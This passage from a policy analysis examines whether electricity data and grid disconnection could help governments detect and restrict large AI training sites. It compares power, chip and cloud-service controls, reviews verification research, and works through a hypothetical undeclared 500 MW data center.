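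The utility also knows only how many megawatts a data center uses, not what its chips are doing. It could ask customers what they will use the power for. Hydro-Québec, Québec's public utility, has a separate rate for customers who devote at least 50 kW to cryptocurrency mining. A customer who requests a connection for another purpose and turns out to be mining within five years can face different charges. But mining is fairly easy to define, while the same AI chips can train a new model one week and serve users the next, so a customer's answer on a connection form could soon be out of date.

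Researchers disagree about how easily governments could share electricity data with each other. Scher and colleagues consider it generally less sensitive than other intelligence, and so easier to share with foreign inspectors. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that a country's grid layout is itself strategically valuable. The two views may be about different data. A list of sites with their yearly electricity use would reveal little that satellites can't see, but a map of lines and major loads could help an attacker choose targets.

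Harack and colleagues suggest a way for countries to compare grid data without exchanging it. One country would submit its declared data and the other its own estimates, and a secure computer would report only whether they matched. This could still leak secrets, because the checking country could choose its estimates so that the answers revealed more than intended. The country being checked might also learn how much its rival already knew.

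### Customer checks miss companies that own their clusters

A know-your-customer rule applies when one company rents computing from another. Among the five largest sites in Epoch AI's November ranking, this clearly happens at New Carlisle, where Amazon supplies Anthropic, and Abilene, where Oracle supplies OpenAI. These two sites have 48% of the five sites' combined IT power. At Colossus 2, SpaceXAI is both the owner and a user, and Meta is building Prometheus and Hyperion for itself. These companies don't get this computing through a cloud provider, so there is no provider to check them.

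Rules on electricity or chip sales would cover both kinds of site, but information about power would also show where a large group of chips is and when it could start working.

Chips could eventually be used to verify their own location. Harack and colleagues describe a method in which a verifier sends a chip an encrypted challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. But Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location. A missing reply would not prove cheating, because AI chips often break down.

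### A utility can disconnect the site

The strongest argument for using electricity as a means of control is that it works on chips already in use, whereas export controls and production limits affect future chips. Harack and colleagues also discuss chips that need a regularly renewed license to run at full speed, but Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take two to five years to develop more secure chips and replace enough of the existing ones. Adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips would take one to three years, while a utility can already cut off power by opening a switch.

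In Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of AI agreements, if inspectors still have doubts about a monitored facility, the last resort is to shut it down, which the operator can do by cutting power from a single point. But in their scenario, every chip is already in a monitored building. Disconnecting an uncooperative company from the grid would not cut off its generators, which are on its own side of the meter.

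Those generators could run the chips only as long as the fuel lasted. A diesel generator produces roughly 14 kilowatt-hours per gallon, so a 500 MW site would burn about 860,000 gallons a day, or around 90 tanker trucks. It would probably have to shut down most of its chips within days. A campus that runs on gas engines, like Stargate Frontier, has no grid connection to cut. It depends on a pipeline, so the government could try to stop the gas instead, but that would involve a different supplier and different laws.

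Cutting power to a site also affects everyone who uses it. Several companies share Colossus 2, and an ordinary cloud campus could have thousands of customers, including hospitals and banks. A cloud company can suspend one account, but a utility usually can't tell one tenant's chips from another's.

A power limit would be less drastic than a full disconnection. *Grid Integration of Gigawatt-Scale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage* (2026) describes studies in which the grid operator sets limits that change over time and the data center adjusts its use. With Rubin chips at 30% utilization, a 500 MW site could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about 13 days. Under a 50 MW limit, the same computation would take more than four months. But the owner would choose which jobs to keep, and could pause its customers' work to give all 50 MW to the training run that worried the government.

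Raising the price of electricity would do even less. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a 500 MW site spends about $30,000 an hour on power. Its servers and networks cost about $310,000 an hour, based on Epoch AI's cost estimates and an assumed four-year life. An owner who paused the chips to save on electricity would idle equipment that costs about ten times as much per hour as the power. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) similarly argues that price signals designed for other customers have little effect on AI training, so operators have no incentive to offer the grid the flexibility they technically have.

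The ability to switch off a company's computers could also be abused. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues advise caution with any verification tool that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use. Utilities have no such approval procedure for AI.

### What energy law allows

Utility regulators are responsible for cost and reliability, not AI. Wiseman and McHale (2026) explain in *Governing the Energy Bottleneck* that US electricity service must be "just, reasonable, and not unduly discriminatory", and they list the obligation to serve among the basic principles of electricity regulation. An AI regulator who asked a utility to refuse service to a company because of its models would be asking the utility to depart from these principles.

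Two FERC orders from 2024 show the limits of control through electricity. One rejected a plan to supply more electricity to an Amazon data center from a nuclear plant owned by the power company Talen. The other rejected special wholesale rates that the power cooperative Basin Electric wanted for large loads, specifically cryptocurrency miners. Regulators can therefore block a data center's power arrangements, but they can also stop a supplier from singling out one kind of computing.

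Wiseman and McHale are writing about energy policy, not responding to AI safety proposals, and their concerns are far from AI risk. They cite PJM's independent market monitor, which found that existing and forecast data center load had raised the revenue of one capacity auction, where utilities pay power plants to be available, by about $7.3 billion, or 82%. Utilities pass these costs on to households. A commission that spent its time on frontier AI training instead of these costs would be neglecting its legal duties.

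Several organizations also share authority to plan, regulate and operate the grid. The Belfer Center's *Project on Grid Integration*, which compares Texas and Virginia, describes how hard it is to coordinate them. Adding an AI regulator would make coordination harder.

A legislature could avoid some of these problems by leaving the judgment about AI to another agency. Utilities commonly wait for a local inspector to approve a building's wiring before they switch on the supply, and they don't repeat the inspection. A law could require a similar approval from an AI regulator for sites above a certain size. The utility would only have to check for a certificate, so it would no longer be discriminating on its own initiative, though a company could still challenge the law.

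### Why governments may not want to use it

States compete for data centers, and a state that imposed AI conditions alone would probably lose projects to its neighbors. States do attach conditions when they have a local reason to. Abreu, of the energy nonprofit VEIC, reviewed state policies and found a trend toward tying tax breaks to measurable benefits for host communities and electricity customers. Those benefits go to the state's own voters, whereas most of the benefit of preventing a dangerous training run would go to people elsewhere.

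The US federal government has been using its energy powers to help AI grow. According to Wiseman and McHale, the Department of Energy has used emergency powers to stop coal plants from retiring, citing AI's need for electricity. Those powers could serve a different policy in future, but using them to restrict AI would reverse current policy.

Recent policy proposals treat power more as a way to support AI or limit its side effects than as a way to control it. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* calls interconnection queues, transformers and local permits strategic bottlenecks, and considers it a mistake to leave them to routine utility regulation while treating AI as a software issue. It argues that power may determine which countries can sustain AI computing. Vanderbilt University's *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026) recommends connection rules that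 prevent cascading outages and data centers that can reduce their demand quickly. An AI regulator could use the equipment that reduces demand, but regulating AI was not the reason for the recommendation.

*Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the think tank ITIF, argues that policymakers should make it easier for every project to connect to the grid, including hospitals and housing, instead of restricting one category of demand. This is a good answer to a shortage of grid capacity, because faster connection studies help everyone in the queue. It doesn't address the case for restricting AI data centers because of what they compute, since a better grid would let developers build them sooner.

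### Power, chips and cloud services compared

| | Power | Chips | Cloud services |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is visible? | A site's size, location and progress | The number and type of chips, and the buyer | The customer and how much computing it rents |
| How early? | Often a year or more before the site opens; months with on-site gas | At the order or sale, roughly a quarter before use | When the customer signs a contract or starts a job |
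| Who holds the data? | Utilities, grid operators and permit agencies | Chip makers, distributors and customs offices | The cloud company |
| What can a government withhold? | Connections, permits and electricity | New chips; with special hardware, the use of installed ones | One customer's access |
| How do companies evade it? | On-site generation, smaller sites, or a move to another jurisdiction | Smuggling, shell companies, older chips, or chips made locally | Owning the chips, using a front company, or renting abroad |

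Of the three, chips have by far the fewest suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, that ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors. In principle, a few cooperating governments could halt production of advanced chips worldwide. Electricity comes from thousands of power plants spread across every country, and anyone with gas, sunlight or a reactor can generate more, so a rule about power works only where the local government enforces it.

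Chip rules can reach further than electricity rules, because a country that controls part of the supply chain can set conditions on exports. A country's cloud rules can cover its own companies' data centers abroad, but not those of foreign providers. Computing that Chinese companies rent abroad would appear in neither Chinese electricity records nor Chinese chip inventories.

### An undeclared 500 MW site

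Suppose a US law requires companies to declare every large AI site to a regulator, and one company starts building a 500 MW training site without declaring it. The company owns the chips and works through an unfamiliar subsidiary, but it doesn't disguise the building. At a peak PUE of 1.2, the site could power about 167,000 Rubin GPUs, the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. A 90-day run at 30% utilization with 8-bit numbers would perform about 6.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 17 times the estimate for Grok 3. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, the project would cost roughly $16 billion.

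The power records would come first. The subsidiary would have to ask a utility for 500 MW, and in PJM's region the utility would have to list the site in the large-load registry. Satellite images would later show a large building with about 250 chillers, if it used the same ones as Colossus 2. The regulator would know the location and approximate opening date, possibly two years ahead. But it wouldn't know that the site was for AI training, and the company could say it was an ordinary cloud data center.

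With on-site gas, the company might avoid both the utility and a long environmental review. At the emission rate in Stargate Frontier's permit, a 500 MW plant would emit about 180 tons of carbon monoxide a year, below the 250-ton threshold for a full federal review in areas with clean air. Spare engines could push emissions closer to the threshold. In Texas, a plant that counted as a minor source could register within weeks. The registration would be public, but the regulator would have to monitor air permits nationwide to find it in time.

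The chip records would show who was behind the project. An order for 167,000 Rubin GPUs can't be for an ordinary cloud data center, and the servers and networks would cost about $11 billion. But the seller wouldn't necessarily know where the chips would be installed. If the buyer already owned a million chips, the order could look like routine expansion. The company might also move older chips from its other sites, with no new sale to notice.

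Cloud providers' customer checks would not detect the company, because it would not be renting capacity. If it rented the same capacity instead, the provider would know its identity from the start and could stop its access without affecting anyone else.

The regulator could do much better by combining power and chip records. It could compare the number of chips each company had bought with the capacity of its declared sites. In this case, 167,000 chips would be unaccounted for. At 2.5 kW each and a peak PUE of 1.2, they would need 500 MW, so the regulator could look for an unexplained load of about that size. It could also use power records to find a new site full of old chips, and chip records to find new chips at an old site.

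Stopping the project would be easier before it opened. Once running, the site would take about two weeks to pass 10²⁷ FLOP, a limit some proposals would set, and cutting the power afterward wouldn't delete a finished model that the company had copied elsewhere. Even before the opening, the regulator probably wouldn't need the utility to withhold power, because it could seek a fine or a court order against a known company in its own country. Disconnection would matter if the company ignored the court. For most domestic cases, electricity is therefore more useful for finding a site early than for shutting it down.

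### How verification researchers use power data

Researchers who design AI agreements mostly use power monitoring to support other methods. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations, six track chip production, five monitor power consumption, and only two include know-your-customer checks for computing providers.

For one country monitoring another, Scher and colleagues rate power monitoring as very useful for clusters of 10,000 H100e or more, but give no rating for smaller ones. They give supply-chain tracking the top rating down to 16 H100e. Within a country, they rate power monitoring as only somewhat useful even for the largest clusters, presumably because the government can require companies to report and can demand sales records. Electricity data is therefore most valuable when one government doesn't trust another's declarations,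 which is also when the data is hardest to get.

Harack and colleagues see a similar role for information about a country's power infrastructure. It reveals very little about what the country's computers are doing, but it can expose data centers missing from the country's declarations.

Baker and colleagues propose six main layers of verification, and grid data is not one of them. One layer uses several kinds of sensors, including power meters inside known AI data centers, to check whether a site's declared work accounts for all its computing. The others are security features in the chips, devices that monitor the network between them, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as less robust supplements.

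Scher and Thiergart make the strongest objection to relying on power. An agreement regulates what AI chips do, so inspectors who found a data center would still have to look for the chips inside it, and fewer than 20 fabrication plants make those chips. Scher and Thiergart assume a state determined to cheat. They still recommend monitoring both chips and data center construction, and they think focusing on data centers may be enough to regulate companies within one country.
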